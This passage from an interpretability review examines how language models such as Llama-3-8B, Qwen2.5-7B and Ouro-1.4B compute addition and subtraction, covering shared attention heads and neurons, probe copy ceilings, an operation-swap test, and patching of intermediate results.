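|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.18 → 99.50 | 0.00 → 58.34 | 0.00 → 1.36 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.44 → 97.69 | 0.10 → 26.65 | 0.00 → 0.10 |
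| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.12 → 98.50 | 0.00 → 73.40 | 0.00 → 10.35 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.60 → 99.11 | 13.60 → 33.55 | 2.29 → 8.18 |

The encoder helped with numbers of familiar length and slightly longer ones, but accuracy was still very low on numbers three or four digits longer. None of the improvement can be credited to the sign vector, because Barman and colleagues tested only addition and never removed the sign vector for comparison. If all the operands were positive, as seems likely, the sign vector was the same in every problem. They also gave GPT-2 a special decoder that writes the answer digit by digit from the right, and gave the three larger models extra training targets such as the carries.

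Kreitner and colleagues trained models on negative numbers. Their BitTokens encode each number in the binary format that computers use for decimals, with one coordinate for each bit, including one for the sign. They also append the number's reciprocal in the same format, so 75 and −75 differ only in their two sign bits. Small language models trained with this code solved additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions almost perfectly. A rival code, FoNE, represents a number's size with circles and puts a minus token in front of negative numbers. Models trained with FoNE also learned to add but struggled to multiply and divide. Kreitner and colleagues attribute this to the circles, which suit addition much better than multiplication. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the best way to represent a sign.

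A separate sign bit makes it easy to negate a number but complicates addition. To compute 7 + (−3) from two sizes and two signs, a network has to detect that the signs differ, subtract the smaller size from the larger and keep the sign of the larger. If circles and a linear term instead represent −3 directly as a negative number, the network could use the same rule for every addition.

Jha, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BRo-JEPA*, built a network of this second kind, but for images of handwritten digits rather than language. It receives a picture of a digit and an operation such as "+3" or "−3", and predicts the resulting digit modulo 10. The network applies the operation by rotating its internal vector, and a minus sign reverses the direction of rotation. They trained it only on +1 and −1, and it then correctly solved 99.44% of problems with ±2 to ±9.

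Giving opposite operations opposite codes was not enough to make a model work on larger steps. In another version, Jha and colleagues represented each operation k as k times one learned vector, so that −3 was the exact opposite of +3, but trained an ordinary MLP to apply it. This version solved 99.32% of problems with +1 and −1 but only 3.48% of those with larger steps, which is worse than guessing.

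## Which heads and neurons serve plus and minus

A language model that uses one code for numbers could still use different heads and neurons to add and subtract. In the small mixed models of Quirke and colleagues, most components served both operations. In pretrained models, addition and subtraction rely on the same layers and mostly the same attention heads, but they share neurons to a lesser extent.

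In the coarsest comparison, Stolfo and colleagues patched the MLPs at GPT-J's last prompt token separately for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The effect peaked at layers 19 and 20 for all four operations. The operations could still use different neurons within those layers, because each layer has thousands of them.

Stolfo and colleagues looked inside layer 19, but only to compare arithmetic with other tasks. They ranked the 4,096 coordinates of the MLP's output by their effect on the answer and took the top 400 for each task. Arithmetic problems in digits and in words shared 50% of these coordinates. Arithmetic problems and factual questions shared 9 to 10%, about the 9.8% expected for two random sets of 400. An overlap between two sets of neurons is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance.

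### Shared attention heads

In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads in Llama-2-7B that matter for arithmetic. They replaced one head's output on a prompt such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" with its output on "42 nothing 34 is equal to", then measured how far the score of the right answer fell. Fewer than 5% of the model's 1,024 heads had a large effect, and disabling those heads lowered accuracy by around 70%. The important heads were almost the same for addition and subtraction, though their effects differed in size.

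Some of these heads attend to the two numbers, and others to the operator, whether it is "plus", "minus" or "times". The operator heads also mattered when Zhang and colleagues tested exponentiation, so these heads seem to fetch whatever operator the prompt contains.

A shared head can still matter more to one operation than to another. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) reports the effect of disabling the heads of the original Llama-7B one at a time. Disabling one head in layer 17 cut accuracy on two-digit addition from 96.8% to 42.9%. Disabling another in layer 14 lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on addition but by 12.1 points on average across the four operations, so that head must matter more to at least one of the others.

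In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads that Llama-3-8B needs to give the right answer a high score. They kept all the MLPs and replaced the output of most heads with an average over arithmetic problems. Six heads were enough for each operation. Measured by the right answer's score, these circuits recovered 97% of the full model's performance on addition and 98% on subtraction.

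Four of the six heads are the same for addition and subtraction. Three of those four also serve multiplication and division. They are L2H2 (head 2 in layer 2), which attends to the operator, L16H21, which attends to the first number, and L15H13, which attends to the second. The two heads that subtraction doesn't share with addition also serve multiplication, so none of the six works only for subtraction.

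Nikankin and colleagues also tested what information these three heads pass on. In 226 − 68, the 68 comes after the minus, so its hidden state could already represent −68 by the time L15H13 reads it. They blocked all earlier attention into the token that each head reads, so that its state could contain information only about that token. The circuit performed as well as before, so it could subtract even when the second number's state had received no information from the minus sign.

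This is the best evidence so far against the signed-operand hypothesis in a pretrained model. Nikankin and colleagues averaged over all four operations, so their averages contain no information about which operator a problem has, unlike those of Mamidanna and colleagues. However, they report the result in one sentence, with no separate figure for subtraction, and they excluded negative answers. The test also shows only that the model doesn't need a signed number, and the model may still form one.

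### When the numbers and the operator arrive

Nikankin and colleagues count layers from zero, so L15H13 is in the sixteenth layer and L16H21 in the seventeenth. This fits the switch at layer 17 in Yan's 2026 patching experiments on the same model. When Yan disabled attention from the seventeenth layer on, accuracy on additions fell to almost zero, but disabling it only from the eighteenth on left at least 99.9% of answers correct. The seventeenth is therefore the last layer whose attention the model needs for addition, and it contains L16H21, the head that fetches the first number.

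Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, replaced the output of whole attention layers and found the same order. The second number reached the last prompt token in layer 15 and the first number reached it in layer 16, with layers apparently also numbered from zero. These layers were the same for addition and subtraction.

*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) found that in the instruction-tuned version of the model, the sum could be read almost perfectly from the last prompt token from about layer 19 on. The right answer first became the highest-scoring token later, between layers 23 and 31, and most often at layer 30.

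The operator can reach the last prompt token much earlier than the numbers, because L2H2 is in the third layer. From there until the sixteenth layer, that token may hold the operator without either number. This is close to what the separate-operator hypothesis requires. A direct test would replace only L2H2's output on a subtraction prompt with its output on an addition prompt and check whether the model adds.

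In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) changed only the operator, but they patched whole attention layers rather than individual heads. They ran GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model with 44 layers, on "78 + 62" and replaced one attention layer's output at the last prompt token with its output for "78 − 62". Doing this in layer 14 lowered the probability of the correct answer, 140, by more than 30%. They suggest that attention in layers 12 to 19 brings in the information from the prompt.

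The swap shows that information about the operator passes through layer 14 and that the model uses it. But the drop doesn't show that the model began to subtract, which would require a corresponding rise in the probability of 16. It also doesn't show that the operator arrives separately from the numbers. The layer's output could include information from the 62, whose state may already have changed because it follows a minus.

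*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* also reports a much later layer for the operator's arrival. The researchers converted the hidden state after each attention layer into token scores, as if it were the final state. In 97.6% of the larger additions, "+" became the top token at layer 37, with an average probability of 0.99. This method detects information only once it has the form of an output token, so the plus could have influenced the calculation from layer 14 and become readable as a symbol only at layer 37.

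In word problems, the prompt may contain no operator, so the model has to choose one. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) treats choosing the operator and filling in the numbers as two stages, and studies each with different pairs of problems. To trace the numbers, the researchers patched hidden states between problems with the same wording but different numbers. After layer 40, replacing the question's hidden states barely changed the answer.

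### A bag of heuristics

Once the numbers and the operator have reached the last prompt token, the MLPs produce the answer. Nikankin and colleagues patched neurons one at a time to find the ones responsible. In Llama-3-8B, the 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough to preserve most of the performance.

Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One in layer 24 responds to subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, when a number has certain digits, or when the answer leaves a particular remainder when divided by a given number. In this "bag of heuristics", many rules together raise the score of the right answer, though none identifies it alone.

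A program sorted the neurons, counting a neuron as following a rule if the rule predicted at least 60% of the problems that activated it most. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less.

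Disabling neurons from several rules at once had a much larger effect. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match the problem, reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it far less. The neurons clearly matter, but this doesn't show that each operation has its own set, because the researchers chose the neurons separately for each problem.

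Only some of these rules depend on the operator. A neuron that detects an even first number can help with both operations. So can one that detects an even answer, since a + b is even whenever a − b is. But a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 has to respond to 100 + 60 and 226 − 68, and not to 100 − 60 or 226 + 68. It must either receive the result from earlier neurons or combine the operator with the numbers itself. Addition and subtraction should therefore share more neurons for remainders and individual operands than for ranges of answers. Sorting the shared neurons by rule would test this.

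### Changing one digit of the answer

Baeumel and colleagues looked for separate groups of neurons that produce the units, tens and hundreds digits of the answer. They studied Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and OLMo-2-7B, which can write a three-digit answer as a single token and so have to work out all three digits before writing it.

To find the neurons for the units, for example, the researchers grouped problems by their two units digits. 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 both belong to the group for 7 and 1. They then gave each neuron a Fisher score, which is high if its activation differs between groups and stays similar within each group:

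Fisher score = Σ n(c) · (μ(c) − μ)² / Σ n(c) · σ²(c)

Here c is a pair of digits, and n(c) is the number of problems with that pair. The neuron's activation on those problems has mean μ(c) and variance σ²(c), and μ is its mean over all problems. Suppose there are only two pairs, equally common, with mean activations of 2 and 4 and a variance of 0.5 each. The overall mean is 3, so the score is 1/0.5 = 2. The researchers calculated scores separately for addition and subtraction and tried thresholds from 0.4 to 1 for including a neuron in a group.

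They then tested the groups by swapping activations between problems. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. If the units group controls only the units digit, copying its activations from the second problem into the first should give 573. The table shows the percentage of swaps that produced exactly the intended answer, over 200 pairs of problems that differed in their second number.

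| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Addition | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Subtraction | 49 | 19.5 | 51 |
| Llama-3-70B | Addition | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | Subtraction | 20.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Addition | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Subtraction | 64 | 53 | 54.5 |

A random change would rarely set one chosen digit to the right value and leave the other two alone, so the groups influence particular digits. But the separation is far from complete. In Llama-3-8B's additions, swapping the units group lowered the probability of the original answer by 78.9 points but raised that of the intended answer by only 30.9. Another 10.6 points went to the answer in which the tens digit changed as well, and nearly 30 went to answers that were not a mixture of the two original results. The table gives each result at the threshold that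 worked best, so the rates are probably somewhat inflated.

In Llama-3-8B, the swaps worked about equally well for the units digit in addition and subtraction, but less well for the tens and hundreds digits in subtraction. This suggests that the model organises both operations by digit. It doesn't show whether the two operations use the same neurons, because every swap was between two additions or two subtractions.

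None of these problems involved carries or borrows, and every answer was a positive three-digit number. In a further test on additions, Baeumel and colleagues copied the units activations from a problem with a carry, 347 + 415, into 347 + 231. This mainly favoured 572, which has the new units digit, over 582, which also includes the carry. Carries therefore seem to depend on other components. The components that handle borrows would be a natural place to look for differences between subtraction and addition, but these experiments did not test borrows.

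### How separate are the neurons?

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the circuits for addition and subtraction are largely distinct. They base this on the 100 neurons with the highest Fisher scores in each layer of Llama-3-8B, which overlap little between the two operations. Averaged over ten layers, the overlap is 19% for the units digit, 9.2% for the tens and 19.8% for the hundreds.

These overlaps are low, but they are far higher than chance. Llama-3-8B has 14,336 MLP neurons per layer, so two random sets of 100 would on average share

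100 × 100 / 14,336 ≈ 0.7 neurons, or 0.7%

The measured overlaps are 13 to 28 times as large as expected by chance. Part of the excess could arise because only some neurons respond to digits, and those neurons would be likely to appear in both sets. But chance would produce an overlap of 19% only if both sets came from the same pool of about 530 neurons, and addition and subtraction would still share that pool.

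The figure for the tens is probably also too low. In six of the ten layers, the number of shared tens neurons is the same whether one compares the top 50 or the top 1,000, and never more than four. Two random sets of 1,000 neurons would share about 70. The ranking for at least one operation probably contained fewer than 50 neurons in these layers, perhaps because it included only neurons above a threshold. If so, dividing the number of shared neurons by 100 understates the overlap. In the other four layers, the overlap for the tens averages 19%, the same as for the units.

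The test problems may have lowered the overlap further. The additions have no carries, so the two digits in each place add up to at most 9, and the subtractions have no borrows, so the upper digit is never smaller than the lower one. Each rule allows 55 pairs of units digits, but only 30 pairs satisfy both. A neuron that responds to 9 and 5 could score high for subtraction, but no addition in the set has those digits in the same place. For the hundreds digits, each operation allows 36 pairs, and only 16 are shared. Using only the shared pairs would remove this effect, and comparing two separate samples of additions would show how much overlap to expect when the operation doesn't change.

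The top 100 neurons are also a small part of the groups that Baeumel and colleagues tested by swapping. At the best thresholds for Llama-3-8B, the three addition groups together contain 60.3% of the neurons in the relevant layers. If the subtraction groups are about as large, the two sets add up to about 120%, so at least a fifth of the neurons in those layers must belong to both operations. "Largely distinct" can therefore describe only the highest-scoring neurons.

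Nikankin and colleagues found a much larger overlap in the same model. They ranked neurons by how much patching them changed the answer, and compared the top 200 per layer for each operation. Averaged over all pairs of the four operations, the overlap was 54%, measured as the number of shared neurons divided by all the distinct neurons in the two sets combined. For two sets of 200, that means about 140 shared neurons (140/260 ≈ 0.54). On average, two operations therefore share about 70% of their top neurons, compared with 1.4% expected by chance. Nikankin and colleagues call the overlap relatively low and write that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique, but a 70% overlap leaves only about 30% unshared between two operations.

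A Fisher score measures how reliably a neuron responds to a pair of digits, whereas the patching used by Nikankin and colleagues measures how much a neuron affects the answer. Their ranking is therefore more relevant for deciding which neurons the model uses. Unlike the other study, theirs didn't divide the neurons by digit, and its problems included carries and borrows. However, the 54% overlap includes multiplication and division, so the overlap between addition and subtraction alone may be higher or lower.

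### Separate neurons behind shared heads

A model could use the same heads for addition and subtraction but partly separate neurons. In the two-neuron formula for s·b, both neurons receive the same inputs, but each serves only one operation. Similarly, one head could deliver the number and another the operator for both operations, while the MLPs use different neurons for each. Neurons whose rules don't depend on the operator could serve both.

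Addition and subtraction therefore share some components in Llama-3-8B, which rules out the hypothesis that they use entirely separate ones. It remains plausible that some neurons matter mainly to one operation. Researchers could test this by disabling the neurons that rank high only for subtraction and measuring accuracy on both operations. If these neurons are specialised, subtraction accuracy should fall and addition accuracy should barely change.

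There is also some evidence that the model's representations of answers partly overlap between addition and subtraction. In the 2025 study, Yan trained a probe to read the hundreds digit of the answer in additions, then applied it to other operations. Its best accuracy was between 60% and 70% on subtractions and above 80% on multiplications, compared with about 10% for guessing. If the model represented subtraction answers in an entirely separate way, the probe should have done little better than guessing on them.

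Yan attributes the lower accuracy on subtractions to features specific to each operation. The probe may instead have relied partly on the two numbers rather than only on the answer. A larger second number makes a sum or product larger but a difference smaller. A probe that had learned to associate large numbers with large answers would therefore work fairly well on multiplications but make mistakes on subtractions, even if the model encoded the answer the same way for each operation.

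## Swapping the operation to test what a hidden state has computed

Yan's probe for the hundreds digit may have relied partly on the two numbers instead of the answer. The same could be true of any probe that seems to read a + b, because if the hidden state holds copies of a and b, the probe can do some of the adding itself. A stricter test changes only the operator. If the network has computed the result, its hidden state should switch from encoding a + b to encoding a − b when the plus becomes a minus, while any copies of the two numbers should stay the same.

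Shalev Merin, an independent researcher working alone, developed this operation swap in a November 2026 preprint and applied it to a few models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Merin set most of the pass criteria before running the experiments and also reports the tests that failed.

### Digits that an ordinary probe misses

The first experiments look at a single digit copied from the question, which is simpler than a sum. Shalev Merin built 137 families of ten prompts from 77 word problems. The prompts in a family are identical except for the last digit of one number, so any difference between their hidden states must come from that digit. Prompts that differ in one token are called minimal pairs. Subtracting a family's average hidden state removes the story, the names and the other numbers, and a probe can then be applied to what remains.

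At the last prompt token of Qwen2.5-7B, this probe identified the digit in new problems with 85% accuracy, averaged over four layers. An ordinary probe, which gets one prompt at a time, was between 13% and 27% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. Training the ordinary probe on 45,249 questions raised its accuracy to 52% at the last layer and to no more than 29% at the others.

The gap was even wider in Ouro-1.4B, which normally passes every token through the same 24 layers four times, as the data release *Depth-recurrent LM probe artifacts* describes. The minimal-pair probe reached 92% to 97%, and the ordinary one 15% to 23%. The ten versions of a question differed only 5 to 7% as much as different questions did, so the much larger differences between questions make the digit hard for the ordinary probe to detect.

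A failed probe on word problems is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a value. This matters less for bare sums such as "What is 247 plus 580?", where an ordinary probe recovered both operands from Ouro with 96% to 100% accuracy. Those prompts differ only in their numbers, as do most prompts in the probing studies of plain arithmetic.

### The copy ceiling

With a successful probe, the difficulty is to rule out that it only reads copies. Suppose the hidden state is an additive code, f(a) + g(b). A linear probe gives each possible result c a score:

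score(c) = w(c) · f(a) + w(c) · g(b) + bias(c)

Here w(c) is the probe's list of weights for the result c. For a given c, the first term can take only ten values, one for each digit a. A second probe could take only the raw digits as input, in one-hot form, where each digit is a list of ten entries with a 1 in its own place and zeros elsewhere. This probe can use those ten values as its weights for a, and do the same for b. It then produces the same scores, so no linear probe on an additive code can beat the best linear probe on the raw digits.

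Shalev Merin calls the accuracy of the probe on the raw digits the copy ceiling. This ceiling can be very low for sums. If all 100 pairs of digits are equally common, every last digit of a + b is equally likely whatever a is, and the same holds for b. A standard regression probe on the pair therefore does no better than chance. On bare additions, a probe on Ouro's last prompt token read the last digit of the sum with 71% accuracy against a ceiling of 10%, so the hidden state must have contained more than copies of the two digits.

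The hidden state may not have contained the sum, however. In a second set of bare additions, the probe for a + b beat its copy ceiling by 37 percentage points, but the probe for a − b beat its own by 46, even though Ouro was given no subtractions. The number helix can explain this, because a + b and a − b use the same products of sines and cosines, so both become readable once the network has formed those products. Beating the copy ceiling therefore shows only that the network has combined the two numbers in some way.

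This second experiment used remainders after division by 5 instead of last digits. Since a + b and a − b are always both even or both odd, a probe for the last digit of one can get part of its accuracy from whether the other is even or odd, which doesn't help a probe for the remainder.

### The formula for the swap

The swap uses two versions of each word problem. Maya starts with *a* stickers, and somebody gives her *b* more in one version and takes *b* from her in the other. She then uses *c* stickers, so the answers are *a* + *b* − *c* and *a* − *b* − *c*. The model never writes the intermediate result, *a* + *b* or *a* − *b*.

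Shalev Merin first removes from the hidden states everything that a regression can predict from a, b, c and the answer's last digit taken separately. The next step is to group the states by the remainder of a + b and measure how much of the remaining variation the group averages explain in families that did not contribute to them. This is the variance share of a + b. Grouping by a − b gives the other share, and the two are compared on both kinds of problem:

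D₊ = share of a + b − share of a − b, on plus problems

D₋ = share of a − b − share of a + b, on minus problems

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

If a network favoured differences by 0.01 whatever the operator, D₊ would fall by 0.01, D₋ would rise by 0.01, and their average, I, would not change. So I is positive only to the extent that the favoured combination changes with the operator.

To pass, the state needs positive values for both D₊ and D₋, and a value of I that is reliably above zero and at least 0.30 times N, the average share of the combination that the problem requires. If I is clearly below 0.10 times N, the state counts as not following the operation. Anything in between is unclear.

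For Ouro, just before it writes the last digit of a two-digit answer, the shares were as follows.

| | Share of a + b | Share of a − b | Required minus other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus problems | 0.006 | 0.004 | D₊ = 0.002 |
| Minus problems | 0.001 | 0.008 | D₋ = 0.007 |

So I is (0.002 + 0.007)/2 = 0.0045 and N is (0.006 + 0.008)/2 = 0.007. I/N is about 0.64, close to the 0.63 that Shalev Merin reports and about twice the pass mark.

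### Why the first version failed

An earlier version of the swap compared probe accuracies instead of variance shares, and Ouro passed it too. On plus problems, the probe for a + b exceeded its copy ceiling by 21 points and the probe for a − b by 8. On minus problems, the margins were 8 points for a + b and 27 for a − b.

Shalev Merin then tried the swap on a case with a known answer. Qwen2.5-7B solved two-step problems in which it wrote out the intermediate result, and that result was correct in 91% of 12,000 prompts. The model must have computed the result by one token before writing it, but the accuracy-based swap gave an I of only 0.017, below the required 0.05.

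Probes identified four random functions of the two digits with 99% to 100% accuracy, and did as well on the sum and the difference. This would be expected if the hidden state has a distinct pattern for every pair of digits, because a linear probe can then attach any label to any pair. Accuracy therefore doesn't distinguish these functions, but variance shares still can, since one combination of the digits may account for much more of the variation than another that is just as readable.

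The pass mark of 0.30 comes from artificial data. Shalev Merin generated 420 sets of hidden states that contained copies of the inputs and some mixture of them, but no part devoted to a + b or a − b. Some mixtures multiplied pieces of the number codes, some came from a random network, and others gave each pair of numbers its own random code. The highest ratio of I to N in any set was 0.19, and the pass mark is 1.5 times that, rounded up. None of 420 fresh sets reached it. The accuracy-based version was much less safe, because mixing alone produced an I of up to 0.14, almost as high as Ouro's 0.157. A real network may also mix numbers in ways that none of these artificial sets imitate.

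The new version then passed on two problems it had not been developed on, with ratios of 0.65 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.48 in Mistral-7B. Mistral replaced Qwen2.5-1.5B, which solved 78% of its problems when the rules required 80%. Shalev Merin chose Mistral after seeing this result but did not change the formula. In both successful tests, the model was about to write the value, and the value explained 11 to 15% of the remaining variance. The swap has therefore been validated in pretrained models only on signals more than ten times as strong as the one in Ouro.

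A further test used five small transformers trained from scratch on a task in which they compute and use an intermediate value but never write it out. In all five, the swap passed at the token where the model uses the value. It also passed at every other token tested, including ones where a separate analysis found no use. A probe could read the value at those tokens too, so the value was probably present there. Passing the swap is therefore evidence that a value is present at a token, but not that the model uses it there. One of 270 artificial sets also passed in this setting, which was a false positive.

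### The intermediate result in Ouro

In Ouro, the needed combination explains less than 1% of the remaining variance. When Shalev Merin also removed what the carry and the borrow can explain, the ratio fell from 0.63 to 0.57, still well above the pass mark of 0.25 recalculated for this design. But D₊ fell to 0.001, and its confidence interval only just excluded zero, so a slightly stricter confidence level would have made the result unclear instead of a pass.

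A hidden state that mixes the answer with a copy of c can also produce this pattern, because adding c back to the answer gives the intermediate result. If Maya has 30 stickers, receives 30 and uses 13, she has 47 left, and adding back the 13 gives 60, which is a + b. On minus problems, the same step gives a − b, so the hidden state will seem to contain the intermediate result whether the problem adds or subtracts b. The regression doesn't prevent this, because it removes the answer and c only as separate parts. No probe can separate the two explanations, since they predict the same value in every problem.

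An earlier token could separate them, because at the end of the sentence that gives b, the model hasn't yet read c and so can't have computed the answer. The result of the swap there was unclear, with an I of about zero. Shalev Merin added weak running totals to artificial states and estimated that the test would probably have detected one as strong as the later signal. Replacing the whole hidden state at every token after b in that sentence changed the answer in only 0.1% of pairs, whereas replacing the state at b's own token changed it in 91%. Ouro apparently reads b from b's token later, instead of storing a running total at the end of the sentence.

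The swap can show that the operator and the numbers have interacted by a certain token and layer, but not whether the minus arrived there as a separate variable or already attached to b. All four hypotheses require a value somewhere that equals a + b after a plus and a − b after a minus, so even an undisputed pass wouldn't show how the network stores the operator.

### How patching part of a state can mislead

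Testing whether Ouro uses its intermediate result requires replacing that result and nothing else. This means patching a subspace, a chosen set of directions in the hidden state, but such a patch can change the answer for reasons unrelated to whether Ouro uses the result.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how. Take a state with two coordinates. The first differs between two prompts, but no later component reads it. The second can change the answer, but is zero in both prompts. Let one prompt have the state (1, 0) and the other (0, 0). Copying the whole first state into the second prompt gives (1, 0), and the answer stays the same. Now copy only the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The first state has a component of 1/√2 along it and the second has none, so the patched state is

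(0, 0) + (1/√2) · (1, 1)/√2 = (0.5, 0.5)

The second coordinate is no longer zero, so the patch can change the answer by activating a pathway that neither prompt uses. Makelov and his co-authors found such a direction inside an MLP that contributes almost nothing to the task they studied. They argue that patches to the hidden state between layers are less prone to the illusion than patches inside an MLP.

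Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that the problem is common when researchers train a direction to change the answer as much as possible. The effects of patching each perpendicular part of a state add up to roughly the effect of patching the whole state, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the answer back. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a trained direction moved the verdict on a film review three times as far as patching the entire state did. Training the direction to match the effect of the whole input, rather than to maximise its own effect, removed most of the excess across fourteen models. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers dispute the dormant pathway as an explanation of one of the original cases, but their own comparison with the whole state doesn't depend on that explanation.

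An operator direction trained to turn 7 − 3 into 10 might well succeed even if the network doesn't store the operator at that location. Patching in the whole hidden state from 7 + 3 at the same location would show how much of the effect the network itself can produce.

### Does Ouro use the intermediate result?

Shalev Merin derived the directions for a + b from the average hidden states of problems grouped by the last digit of a + b, without training on how those directions affect the answer. The experiments then compared the effects of replacing these directions, the directions for the answer, and random directions.

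This method worked in a case where the truth was known. When Qwen2.5-7B is asked for the capital of a given city's country, it has to identify the country without writing it. Replacing the country's directions at the city's token with another country's produced the other country's capital in 79% of 1,038 pairs, compared with 85% when the whole state was replaced. At the last prompt token, a simple readout could identify the country 92% to 100% of the time from layer 12 on, but replacing either the country's directions or the whole state there changed nothing in the layers tested.

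In the Ouro experiment, Shalev Merin paired plus problems that had the same c but different values of a + b. Replacing the answer's directions after the third loop made the model write the other problem's last digit in 90% of pairs, while replacing those for a + b did so in 1.7%. But by then the finished answer might have overridden a change to a + b, so Shalev Merin also replaced the directions after each of the first three loops, before the answer had settled. Replacing the answer's directions then changed the digit in 91% of pairs, compared with about 4% for the a + b directions and 0.3% for random ones.

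By the rule chosen in advance, this counted as "not used", because the directions for a − b did slightly better than those for a + b. That rule turned out to be poor, because in the small transformers, directions for the opposite operation changed the answer about as often as the right ones, even where the model clearly used the value. Compared with random directions alone, 4% is a real effect, but it is below the 10-point gain the tests require.

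In the small transformers, Shalev Merin blurred the data used to find the directions until the signal was as faint as Ouro's. Replacing those directions still changed the answer in 44% to 98% of pairs. This suggests that the method can work with a faint signal, which makes it less likely that Ouro relies heavily on the value at that token. Ouro could still rely on it heavily, because the blurring made the value harder to measure without making it fainter inside the model.

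### Intermediate results before a chain of thought

Models usually solve problems with several steps by writing out their working, known as a chain of thought. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, asked whether a model already has its results before it starts writing. Their problems look like this:

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

The numbers are single digits and the operators are plus or minus. The model restates the equations, writes B = 5, and then gets A = 6. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each variable at each token and layer of nine models. No calculation in the training set appeared in the test set, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorising pairs. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* did not rule out that possibility for its sign probe.

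Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, the best probe predicted B with 50.5% accuracy and A with 17.9%. Once the model was writing, accuracy for both reached at least 97%. For six of the nine models, accuracy for A before writing was 17.8% or 17.9%, which suggests that those probes only predicted the most common answer. In patching experiments, replacing hidden states in the written steps often changed the final answer, while replacing them in the question had little effect. Kudo and colleagues conclude that models compute both values only as they write.

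Both objections to the minimal-pair experiments also apply to the probing evidence here. A probe can fail to read a value that is present, and 50.5% accuracy on B might reflect copies of the 2 and the 3, or some mixture of them. When Shalev Merin repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-7B, the probe read B with 64% accuracy. Probes beat the copy ceiling by 12 to 38 points, so the model had clearly combined the two numbers in B's equation before the chain began. But the results of the operation swap were unclear. The difference between the two numbers explained more of the variance than their sum on both addition and subtraction problems, with only a small part following the operator.

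This doesn't prove that B was absent. In the same model and in Mistral-7B, the swap gave the same pattern three tokens before the model wrote B, but a clear pass one token before. The test may be too weak to detect B further ahead.

Patching a subspace also did not establish whether the model uses an early result. In a shorter format, where the model writes only "B = 5, A = 6", replacing B's directions at the end of its equation changed the written B in 30% of pairs. However, B depends on the digit at that token, so its directions also carry a copy of the digit. After Shalev Merin removed the copy, the replacement changed B in only 2% of pairs, while replacing only the copied digit changed B in 96%.

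Removing the copy can hide a value that shares directions with it. When Qwen answered without a chain, removing the copy and the answer left only 35% to 54% of B's directions. In the small transformers, when a removal left 26% to 44% of a value's directions, the test failed to detect the value's use in two of five models, even with a strong signal. The subspace tests without a chain are therefore weak evidence about whether Qwen uses B.

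### Replacing every token in between

Patching the whole hidden state avoids having to choose directions within it. Shalev Merin had Qwen2.5-7B answer directly and looked at the five tokens between the end of B's equation and the token just before the answer digit. If the model computes B while processing the equation and carries the value forward through those tokens, replacing the hidden states of all five at every layer should carry forward the wrong value of B.

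The pairs had equal answers. For example:

A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2, so A = 6

A = 2 + B, B = 3 + 1, so A = 6

If the first problem receives the second one's B, which is 4, the model should answer 1 + 4 = 5. Neither problem has that answer, so the model couldn't get it by copying a finished result. A second experiment used pairs with the same first number in A's equation but different answers. In those pairs, the model would give the other problem's answer whether it received B, a digit or the finished answer. The table shows how often the model gave the predicted answer, with 1,000 pairs per column.

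| Hidden states replaced at every layer | Equal answers, first digit of B's equation differs | Equal answers, second digit differs | Different answers, first digit differs | Different answers, second digit differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The differing digit's own token | 90% | 88% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| All five tokens in between | 0.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 8.3% |
| Only the "=" before the answer | not tested | not tested | 5.8% | 5.4% |

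The model almost never passes B alone through these tokens. Instead, it reads the digits from their positions in the equation in late layers. Replacing a digit's token had a large effect up to layer 22 of 28 and almost none after layer 23.

These results support Kudo and colleagues on the intermediate result, and they are better evidence than a probe, which read B at up to 58% at a token the model wasn't using. They are less decisive about the final answer. The 8% in the second experiment is too high for chance, and most of it comes from the "=" that opens the answer line. The model may hold a weak version of the answer there, or of B together with the other number, one step before it writes the digit. Whether that is early depends on whether the "=" counts as part of the question. The tests also don't show whether B exists before a written chain, because in the original format the model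 restates the equation and can calculate from its own text.

The evidence covers one of the nine models and a small set of calculations. The rules for the equal-answer problems allow only 240 different calculations, so a model could have learned many of them as whole patterns, which would also make it fetch all the digits late. The patches also used only problems that Qwen answered correctly. This matters for the minus sign because, in a related set of direct-answer problems, Qwen's accuracy was 88% when B was a sum, 64% when B was a difference, and 38% when both steps were subtractions. In that last case, as in 9 − (5 − 2), the final number has to be added.

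## Generalising to new arrangements of plus and minus

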